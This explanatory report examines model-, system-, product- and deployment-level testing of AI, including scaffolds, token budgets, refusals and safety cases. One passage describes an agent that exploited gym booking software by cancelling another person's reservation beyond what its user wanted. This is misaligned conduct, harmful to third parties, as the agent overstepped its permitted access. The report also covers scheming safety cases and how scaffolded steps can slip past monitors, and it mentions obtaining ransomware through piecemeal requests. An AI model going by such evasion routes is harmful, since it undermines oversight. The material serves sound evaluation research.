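# Model-level and system-level assessment of deployed AI

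## What can be assessed: the model, the system, the product or the deployment?

Assessing an AI for dangerous capabilities means testing whether it could help someone build a weapon, break into computers or do comparable damage, or could do such things by itself. Companies that develop advanced AI run these assessments before a release, and governments and independent groups run their own. Testers may examine the trained model alone, the model together with tools and supporting software, the finished product with its safeguards, or the product in use among real people. The same model can look dangerous at one level and acceptable at another, so the choice of level can affect whether a company may release it, to whom, and in what form.

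The model, the system, the product and the deployment all depend on a file of numbers called weights. A modern AI model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units, and its weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples. After that, they stay the same until someone trains the model further, regardless of the software built around it.

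### One set of weights, four levels

Suppose testers assess a single set of weights on one dangerous task, breaking into a small company's network, which they simulate on their own machines. The model gets 100 attempts. The numbers in this example are invented.

The model on its own receives a written description of the network and must write a complete attack in a single answer. Twelve of its 100 answers work. The testers then add a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, planning steps or repeated attempts. Testers often call a scaffold used in a test a harness. The model can now run a command, read the error message and try something else, and 48 attempts succeed. The developer then turns this system into a product with customer accounts, terms of use and a classifier. The classifier is a separate program that reads requests, outputs or internal activity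 and flags or blocks dangerous ones. Testers who pose as customers and do their best to get around the classifier succeed 5 times in 100.

Then the product goes on sale, and over a year 200 members of the public try to use it to break into a network. A success rate of 5 in 100 would give ten successes, but only two attempts succeed because most real networks have better defences than the simulated one. A security firm also buys access, and the developer switches the classifier off for the firm's vetted staff. The staff succeed 48 times in 100, always on networks whose owners hired them to look for weaknesses, and nobody is harmed.

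| Level | What it includes | What a test there measures | What it leaves out | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained weights, run with no added software beyond what is needed to produce output | What the weights can produce from a prompt, and how they tend to respond | Tools, repeated attempts, outside safeguards, users | 12 of 100 |
| System | One or more models with scaffold, tools, data sources and permissions | What the combination can carry out | The product's safeguards and access rules; the skill and aims of real users | 48 of 100 |
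| Product | The system as offered to users, with its safeguards, access rules and terms of use | What a tester posing as a customer can obtain | How many people try, what they do with the result, how well the targets defend themselves | 5 of 100 |
| Deployment | A product or system in use by particular people in a particular setting, inside or outside the developer's company | What happens: attempts, incidents, harm and benefit | Other settings, and rare events that have not happened yet | Public: 2 break-ins in a year. Security firm: 48 of 100, no harm |

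The weights are the same in every row. Tools raised the score from 12 to 48, and safeguards lowered it to 5. The security firm has the highest score and the least harm. Real differences may be larger or smaller than these, and a badly built scaffold can lower a score.

Some safeguards are part of the model's weights. Refusal training, for example, changes the weights so that the model declines dangerous requests. It also makes the model's skill harder to measure, because a refusal and a failed attempt both score zero. Testers who want to know what the model could do therefore often use a helpful-only variant, a version trained or adjusted so that it almost never refuses. If the helpful-only variant of the invented model succeeded 30 times and the released version 12 times on the same tasks, about 18 of the released version's failures would be due to refusals rather than lack of skill. But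 the variant is a second set of weights, so this comparison assumes that the extra training changed how often the model refuses without changing its skill.

Testers use the term "elicitation" for efforts to bring out the most a model can do, including better prompts, further training, more attempts and better scaffolds. A low score after brief, casual prompting is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Elicitation also makes it harder to separate the model from the system, since adding a good scaffold is one of the main ways to elicit an ability.

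The line between model and system is less settled than the table suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", and many of the 43 describe a model only by its place in a system. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. By that definition, a classifier is part of the system and refusal training is part of the model, though a customer whose request is refused cannot tell which caused the refusal.

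Laws such as the EU's AI Act give separate duties to providers, who develop and supply a model or system, and deployers, who put it to use, so a vague boundary between model and system makes it unclear who has which duties. Sun and colleagues recount a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault, rather than the developer of the underlying model, because system-level components had elicited the material. Sun and colleagues also cite Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT, which the data protection authority based on the personal data used to train the underlying model. The service returned once OpenAI had added disclosures, but the data may well have stayed in the model's weights, and changes to the service could not remove it.

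The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) illustrates the distinction with GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Its "system" includes what the table calls a product. The finer division is useful for dangerous capabilities, because tools and safeguards push the result in opposite directions and a single score for "the system" hides both effects. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) treats the boundary as relative. An assessment may cover a model alone or an agent (an AI that uses tools to work towards a goal over many steps) that already contains its own scaffold and guardrails, and that agent may itself become a component of something larger. A claim to have tested "the system" is therefore hard to use until the tester lists the parts.

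### Capability, access and harm

Much confusion about test results comes from failing to separate what the AI can do, what a given user can get from it, and how much harm is likely to follow.

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks an AI can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". For the invented model, 12 and 48 are both correct answers, depending on the conditions. Large developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which their own frameworks require stronger safeguards. Frameworks differ on whether to rate the model as if it had no safeguards (a pre-mitigation rating) or to assess the risk that remains with safeguards counted (a post-mitigation rating).

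Capability is also separate from propensity, which is how a model tends to behave across situations, such as how readily it deceives or flatters. According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations measure one or the other under controlled conditions. They work largely at the model level, on isolated prompts and responses, and do not consider the interface or who is using the system and why.

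How much a user can get from an AI depends on the user as much as on the AI. Researchers measure this with an uplift study, in which some people do a task with the AI's help and others do it with, for example, only an internet connection. An expert may gain nothing from a model that helps a novice do most of the task. It also depends on access. A customer may get very little from a model that scores 48 in the laboratory if they can only use it through a good classifier. If the developer releases open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run or alter them, the customer can run the model without the classifier.

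Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A capability score measures neither. To get from a score of 48 in 100 to an estimate of harm, an assessor needs to know how many people will attempt an attack, how good the defences are, and how much harm a successful attack would do. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, while marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. In the invented example, the two break-ins belong to the residual risk. If both intruders could have done the same with a free program from the internet, the marginal risk was close to zero, which might support a different decision.

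Harm can also occur when no user intends it. Lu and Bengio describe a case, reported by ABC News in August 2026, in which an Australian user asked an AI agent if it could move him up from fourth place on the waitlist for a gym class. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude, found that the booking software did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested the weakness by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user immediately told it to reverse this, but it could not. Lu and Bengio assign the causes to different levels. The model pursued a better place in the queue by an illegitimate route, the agent had access to functions that the normal interface did not expose, and the gym's software accepted a cancellation without checking ownership. The exploit took very little hacking skill, so a high capability score is unlikely to have been the warning sign.

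### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers have assessed dangerous products in their context of use for decades. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this older tradition "downstream" and uses "upstream" for the work of frontier AI developers on what a general model can do, mostly apart from any particular application. Its example of downstream thinking is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot has to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the engineers limit its force and concentrate on the integrity of its control software. In a factory, the people at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and their main protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

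A downstream assessment begins with a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering a drug at the wrong rate. Engineers trace the hazard back to the faults that could cause it, such as a sticking valve, and add controls like redundant parts until the risk is acceptable. In an upstream assessment, assessors begin with a level of capability and consider how it might affect society if left unchecked. Google DeepMind's framework, in the version that McDermid and colleagues examined, set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. A safety engineer would not call these hazards. Autonomy, for example, means a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself. It could contribute to many kinds of harm, but the copies might also do something harmless or useful, such as drawing cats or searching for markers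 of cancer.

Downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations or hours, whereas jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round the safeguards) succeeded in tens of percent of attempts in tests of frontier models. McDermid and colleagues do not call this rate unacceptable, because that depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks mostly leave out. They find the omission unsurprising for such a general technology.

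The upstream approach is broader than model-level testing, since it also relies on safeguards such as input filters, but it doesn't specify a setting. Whether a model can be called "safe" without naming a setting is in dispute. McDermid and colleagues would keep both approaches and connect them. Upstream tests could supply a catalogue of the ways general models go wrong, and downstream engineers could work out what each would mean in their own application. For example, one known weakness is distributional shift, where the world differs from the training data. Engineers working on a self-driving car could ask whether the differences between French and German road signs could lead it onto an unsafe path. McDermid and colleagues admit that the idea is speculative and would need much research.

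### The Gemini 2.5 Pro safety case

AI developers have already borrowed the safety case from downstream engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a defined system is safe enough in a defined setting. In 2025, Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming AI could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that tests showed the model did not have both.

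*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review that took about four person-months and used methods from other safety-critical industries. The reviewers could not establish which system or setting the safety case covered. Its top-level claim concerned an "AI model", and they found no statement of whether that meant the language model alone or also its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. DeepMind also wrote of "internal deployment", which might mean use by its own staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

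The reviewers drew up their own description of a realistic internal deployment. It has eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results, the scaffold, the memory, the gateway to tools, the safety monitors and the language model at the core. By their account, DeepMind's tests cover only the core, but the other ten components can supply abilities that the model lacked in the tests. A model that knows little about its situation may learn a lot from its prompts, stored notes and tool outputs. A scaffold can also chain together steps that look innocent one at a time, so the full sequence escapes notice even if the model has little capacity for stealth. Barrett and colleagues judged that the test results moderately support the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it would lack them in deployment.

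The reviewers found these routes by reasoning and did not demonstrate them on a running system, so the review shows a gap in the argument but does not establish whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They also had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had relied on the safety case to deploy the model or had meant it as research, in which case a loose boundary is easier to excuse. They recommend that reviewers of any safety case ask which decisions it is meant to support and get a description of the system the developer had in mind when writing it.

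## Is safety a property of the model at all?

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case wanted to know which system it covered. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had raised a more basic objection in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe by examining the model alone, because safety depends on where and how people use it. The essay is mainly about misuse, including crime and cheating on homework.

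### The argument from missing context

Whether text or code does damage usually depends on how someone uses it. A person planning misuse can leave anything that would reveal the plan out of the prompt. The model then receives the same words from a criminal as from an honest user, and because it has no other information, it cannot be trained to refuse the criminal and help the honest user.

Suppose 1,000 people ask for the same email and 10 of them are criminals (again, the numbers are invented). A model that refuses half of these requests will turn away about 5 criminals and 495 honest people, and one that refuses them all will turn away 10 criminals and 990 honest people. Training can change how often the model refuses, but it will still turn away 99 honest people for each criminal. Jailbreaks are a separate problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor think developers might be able to fix. Here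 the attacker has no safeguard to get round, because the model is supposed to accept the request.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an email tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails, tailored to a person from public information. But the email might say only that a project has an urgent deadline and that the reader should click a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model. A developer would have to stop a model from writing any emails, including honest marketing, to ensure that it never helped with phishing. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses are better defenses because they work on the message after the attacker has added the link.

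The biology example contains two claims. The first is that a would-be bioterrorist can already read online how to create a pathogen, and that the hard parts are obtaining raw materials, growing cells without killing them or getting infected, and spreading the result. This empirical claim dates from 2024 and could stop being reassuring if models become good at guiding laboratory work. The second is that most of the bioterrorist's questions would be ordinary questions about synthetic biology, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Better models don't weaken the second claim, and they may make the problem worse because their answers to ordinary questions are more useful.

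In their disinformation example, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a model that refuses every request for false information. A propagandist could still ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media research that found true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

### Exceptions and recommendations

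Some outputs are a problem whatever anyone does with them. Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples, sexual images of children and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They think it is important to train models to refuse requests for the child abuse images. They originally included a third example, intimate images made without the subject's consent, but a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the subject consented, so it can only refuse all intimate images or accept the risk. Many developers refuse them all. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a worthwhile trade, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. They concede quite a lot here, since this means a blanket refusal can be right even when the model can't tell good uses from bad ones.

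They also say the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and attacks on the model's inputs. They accept that studying models makes sense for some harms outside the essay's scope, such as people relying on wrong legal or medical advice.

Narayanan and Kapoor make four recommendations. Defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, at the places where attackers use its outputs. Assessors should estimate marginal risk separately for each kind of misuse. Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, because it is always possible to misuse a model. Third parties should lead this work, because a developer that builds the strongest attack it can might discover that its model is useful for hacking, have no way to prevent this, and then have to admit releasing the model anyway. Third parties need scrutiny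 too, they add, since until shortly before they wrote, a few effective altruism organisations had funded much of the evidence on biological risk.

### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He agrees with a number of their points but thinks the general claim goes too far. In his view, intervening on the model sometimes makes sense, and at other times the surrounding system or setting is the better place. He decides case by case, by asking where in building and deploying an AI an intervention would do the most good. He says this takes skill and careful thought, and he rejects any blanket rule that excludes one level.

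The two essays are partly about different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether an examiner can establish that a model is safe without knowing how people will use it, while O'Keefe asks whether changing the model can make people safer. A car inspector can't promise that a car will never hurt anyone, but better brakes still save lives. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't consider red teaming or alignment useless, so the remaining disagreement is about how often changing the model is a good way to reduce harm.

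Safety engineers tend to agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on the definition of safety. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), for instance, describes safety as a property of the whole system that depends on its context, with technical, human and social defences to keep a machine-learning failure from causing harm. It considers safety most effectively assured before deployment, when developers can still change the model easily.

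The correction about intimate images suggests how to make O'Keefe's case-by-case choice. Let p be the chance that a request has a harmful purpose, H the harm that an answer would add if it does, and B the benefit of an answer to an honest user. Refusing is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

In the email example p is 1%, so refusing makes sense only if the added harm, H, is more than 99 times the benefit. That seems unlikely for one more phishing email, but it might be true for an answer that could contribute to a pandemic, even if nearly everyone who asks is a student. H also depends on the other defences, because a phishing email that a scanner will catch adds very little harm.

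Defences outside the model can also be poor, and where they are, a model's refusals are worth more, even if they sometimes fail. A paper on AI and security policy from the blog Educated Guesswork says that nobody can reliably detect much of the malicious content that AI generates, and that detection is imperfect even for child abuse images. Email scanners have had decades to improve, but there is no equally effective scanner for disinformation.

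### When the purpose is visible

A request for software that encrypts a hospital's records and displays a ransom note has very few honest explanations, so p is high and refusing turns away few honest users. For a request for help encrypting a folder, p is close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's examples are of this second kind, and their argument is strongest there because the text gives almost no evidence of intent. An attacker can often get ransomware by requesting it in harmless-looking pieces, but only if they know what the pieces are. Refusals may therefore stop beginners much more often than experts, and the protection they give depends on how many attackers are beginners.

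A single request is also the hardest thing to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that it is easier to decide whether an account has broken the rules, because it may have made hundreds of requests. They were arguing for human analysts to review past records, but an agent working on a long task also accumulates a history, which by 2026 could be very long. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised Google's account of a software project that it said its agents had carried out from a single prompt. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still thought the project added to growing evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help.

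The phishing example changes when one agent carries out the whole attack as a long task. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor described a possible future AI that could collect information from social media profiles, write the phishing email, take over the victim's account, extract data and hide the traces. An attacker who gives all of this to one agent can't keep the malicious part out of its context, because the agent has to handle the stolen account. The whole sequence looks malicious even though the email may look innocent. To hide the purpose, the attacker has to divide the work between separate sessions or models and combine the results without their help, which loses some of the benefit of using an agent.

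An attacker breaking into a network can also lie to the agent and say that the network's owner has hired them to test its defences. A real tester's session might look exactly the same. In the earlier invented example, the security firm got full access because the developer had vetted its staff. The developer could not have learned what it knew about these users from their requests, so no improvement to the model could have replaced the vetting.

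Agents also cause harm that no user wanted, as with the gym waitlist. The argument from missing context is much weaker here, because nobody is hiding anything from the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited use inside the company of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had not captured and paused access. Before restoring limited access, the company built new evaluations, worked on the model's alignment over long tasks, added monitoring of whole action sequences, and gave users more visibility and control. The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because use revealed failures the tests had missed. It also supports O'Keefe, because OpenAI considered the model worth changing as well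 as the software around it.

### The limit set by the weights

Even if safety depends entirely on context, the weights limit what the model can do in any context. Suppose skilled testers give a model good tools and many attempts, remove its refusals, and still can't get a working cyberattack. A criminal with the same tools is unlikely to get one either, whether or not the product has a classifier. The developer can learn this without predicting who the customers will be.

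A negative result is only as reliable as the elicitation behind it. In the earlier example, the bare model's 12 in 100 was not a limit, because a scaffold raised it to 48. Tools such as web search can also supply knowledge that the weights lack. A positive result is more reliable, because a model that carries out an attack once in a realistic test has the ability to do so. The remaining question is who can access that ability.

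Developers can try to lower the limit by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. The University of Oxford (2025) reported on a model trained this way to exclude material on biological threats. The model resisted later training on up to 25,000 papers about topics such as virology and bioweapons, over 10,000 training steps and more than 300 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The university describes the filtering as more than ten times as effective as the best earlier methods. *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the work, explains that filtering is useful for open weights because refusal training and input filters only suppress knowledge, and can plausibly work only while users reach the model through interfaces that the developer monitors.

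Filtering avoids the need to identify the criminal, because a model that lacks the knowledge can't give it to anyone. Anthropic tried using software to score each training document for harmfulness and remove those above a threshold. A stricter threshold made the model safer, but also less useful to honest users. Anthropic's researchers called it an open question how precisely such filtering can target harmful information, since the same general science serves legitimate and malicious users. The same problem arose with users' questions in the biology example.

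*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes alignment, which depends on context and preferences, from hard limits on what a model can do even when someone is trying to get around them. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns alignment and has less force against such limits. But the position paper finds that controls on the training data, the weights and the running system each fail differently when used alone, and it recommends combining them. It leaves open the problem that a model may be able to assemble a dangerous ability from harmless things it has learned.

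*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind also addresses misuse at several levels. The company tries to identify dangerous capabilities early, then uses security, access restrictions, monitoring and model safeguards to keep them from people who would misuse them.

### What to do with a dangerous result

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to misuse in May 2026 with *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a response to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson had argued that AI develops dangerous abilities that even its developers don't know about, so governments may have to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan object that restricting releases relies on a single chokepoint. Controls on nuclear weapons could at least rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but the main techniques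 for building AI are widely known, and adversaries can match the leading models within months. The restrictions also fall on companies that make general tools instead of on the people who misuse them. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spread defences across society, an approach they call resilience.

They do see a use for testing models before release. They write that, if done well, it could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities. This is close to the early warning they recommended in 2024, and it fits Thompson's worry too, because people can't prepare for an ability that nobody has found. They disagree with Thompson about what should happen after a worrying result. Holding the model back makes most sense if competitors are far behind and defenders would use the delay, for instance to repair vulnerable software. If another company will release open weights with the same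 ability in three months, a delay achieves much less.

The missing-context argument shows that no test of a model on its own can certify that nobody will misuse it. It doesn't settle whether a particular model should be released, or how much a refusal is worth in a particular field. Those questions require estimates of how much harm an answer would add, how many honest users a refusal would turn away and how much the other defences would catch. For agents, they also require measuring how much tools and scaffolding add to what the same weights can do.

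## How much do tools and scaffolding change measured capability?

In the invented example, a scaffold raised the number of successes from 12 in 100 to 48 with the same weights. In published comparisons, the difference between two setups ranges from undetectable to more than 80 percentage points. The size of the difference seems to depend mostly on whether the weaker setup lacked something the model needed.

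### What a scaffold adds

A model on its own produces text. When that text includes a command, a scaffold can run it and add the result to what the model reads next. The model can then leave exact work, such as arithmetic or a search through thousands of possibilities, to an ordinary program. It can also use error messages from failed code to correct its mistakes.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model Astra played a set of puzzle games in a setup that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and for moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the games, treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The people who played the games for comparison had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

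Retrieval supplies knowledge that the weights lack. The scaffold searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. An attacker's agent could use it to look up a software flaw discovered after the model's training ended.

Long tasks also need memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the record of a long task outgrows it. Some scaffolds drop the oldest messages. Others use compaction, in which the model summarizes the earlier work and continues from the summary. An agent that finds a password at step 20 of a break-in and needs it at step 250 will fail if the scaffold has dropped it by then.

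Scaffolds can also make a model plan. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), by METR, a group that measures the abilities of AI agents, describes two scaffolds the group uses in its tests. In the simpler one, ReAct, the agent takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. In Triframe, one copy of the model first suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals, so that only the best-rated action goes ahead. Plans can also do harm. In another scaffold, METR saw Claude Opus 4.5 make a four-step plan, realise only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submit it anyway.

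### Repeated attempts

A scaffold can also let the model try again. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. A tester who allows one attempt will report a 10% success rate, even though an attacker who can try ten times will probably succeed.

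The formula applies to a single task, and it can mislead if p is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model scores 10% on a set of 100 tasks. If it has a 10% chance on every task, ten attempts at each will solve about 65 of them. If it always solves the same ten tasks and never solves the other 90, ten attempts will still solve only ten. A tester has to repeat individual tasks to find out which case the model is closer to.

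To benefit from repeated attempts, a user also needs a way to recognise success. A hacker can tell when they have gained access to a computer, but someone who asks ten times for a laboratory protocol may be unable to tell which version would work. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tested the effect of repeated attempts on tasks where agents organise scattered information, running GPT-5.6 Terra three times on each task in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Combining the three runs without the answer key changed the average score by −0.2 or +0.5 points, depending on the method, and used three times as many tokens. Using the key to pick the best run added 4.5 points.

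*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models that could submit an answer many times. In one condition the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other it was told only that the answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback made no significant difference to eventual success on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, or TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Even the figures without feedback are generous, because they count a run as a success if any of its answers was right. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most of the benchmarks.

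An agent can also spend extra tokens on continuing one long attempt, to try to learn from its failures. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) compared this with starting afresh. They gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens on open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster, and rated the solutions with Elo scores, as in chess. Independent attempts provide an exact baseline because each of n + m such attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the best of n beats the best of m with probability n/(n + m). On the Elo scale that is a lead of 400 × log10(n/m) points, so ten times as many attempts always add 400 points.

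The agents kept improving throughout. Several gained faster than this standard at first, but in the combined results all four were gaining more slowly by the time they reached the largest budgets. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions. This beat a single long session by 264 points, which corresponds to a better solution about 82% of the time, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points. But McFadyen and colleagues found that on FrontierMath, with 10 million tokens in total, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run. A tester who tries only one way of dividing the tokens may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

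### Early estimates in training compute

A ten-point rise can mean very different things on different benchmarks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) addresses this by converting gains into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a tool, and a model without the tool would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

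Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. They estimated that GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the tools improved performance on those benchmarks by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

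| Technique | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and time | Unchanged |
| Memory retrieval | Stored text similar to the current text | Over 43 on one text-prediction dataset, lower on others | Under 1.1 times |
| Chain of thought | An instruction to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
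| LATS agent | Sub-tasks for copies of the model, with memory | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | About 80 times |
| Verifier | Ratings of 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on other researchers' published results rather than their own experiments. They could often estimate only a lower limit, and they had little confidence in any single figure. A gain of 20 doesn't make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the compute, because extra training improves almost everything, whereas a tool like a calculator helps with arithmetic. Some of the techniques, including Toolformer, also involve further training, so not all of the gain comes from the scaffold.

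The models are now very old, so these factors are not a sound basis for estimates about a model from 2026. The finding about low cost may hold for longer. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many people who could never afford to build a leading model could afford to improve one.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize published a comparison of GPT-6 Astra's performance on its benchmark with two different harnesses. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the benchmark, which consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score measures the player's efficiency relative to a human baseline, not just the share of games solved.

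ARC Prize reported a best result of 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The two results come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, but the full results allow a comparison at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
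| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The second harness added 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. As TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra scored higher in the second harness with no reasoning effort than in the first with maximum effort. It also cost less. Small differences within a column mean little, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

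The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. Under this constraint, Astra invented a compact notation for object positions and its planned moves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

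OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examined how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed an even larger difference.

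ARC Prize uses the Standard result to compare models because every model gets the same interface. The Provider Adapter depends on each company's own features, so a higher score might come from a better model or from better software around it. ARC Prize also believes a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

Another reason it kept harnesses built for particular games off its main leaderboard was that their builders can put their own understanding of the game into them. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with such a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. This objection applies much less to the Provider Adapter, which manages memory and contains no strategy for any game.

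Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure for Astra. TNW says that many reports, including its own, compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

The right harness for a test of dangerous capabilities depends on what the test is meant to find out. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter better indicates what a customer could do with Astra, because OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its own products.

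### Token budgets in cyber tests

Testers have to stop an agent at some point, usually after a set number of tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied how much this limit matters with the security company Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's tasks needed a budget between 10 and 50 million tokens before any attempt succeeded.

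Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of points. In a hypothetical case where each doubling adds 4 points, using eight times the tokens would add 12 points, and adding another 12 would take 64 times the original budget. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost AISI about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Evaluations become expensive when they run many tasks several times each.

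AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of a larger token budget by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given probability. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. At a probability of 80%, the horizon of the best current models rose from roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI found that tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI thinks one simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

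AISI and Irregular compared old and new models in the same type of scaffold and found that the larger budget helped newer models more. This suggests that the ability to use a long run depends partly on the model, though they could not measure exactly how much came from the model and how much from the scaffold. Progress was also uneven, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

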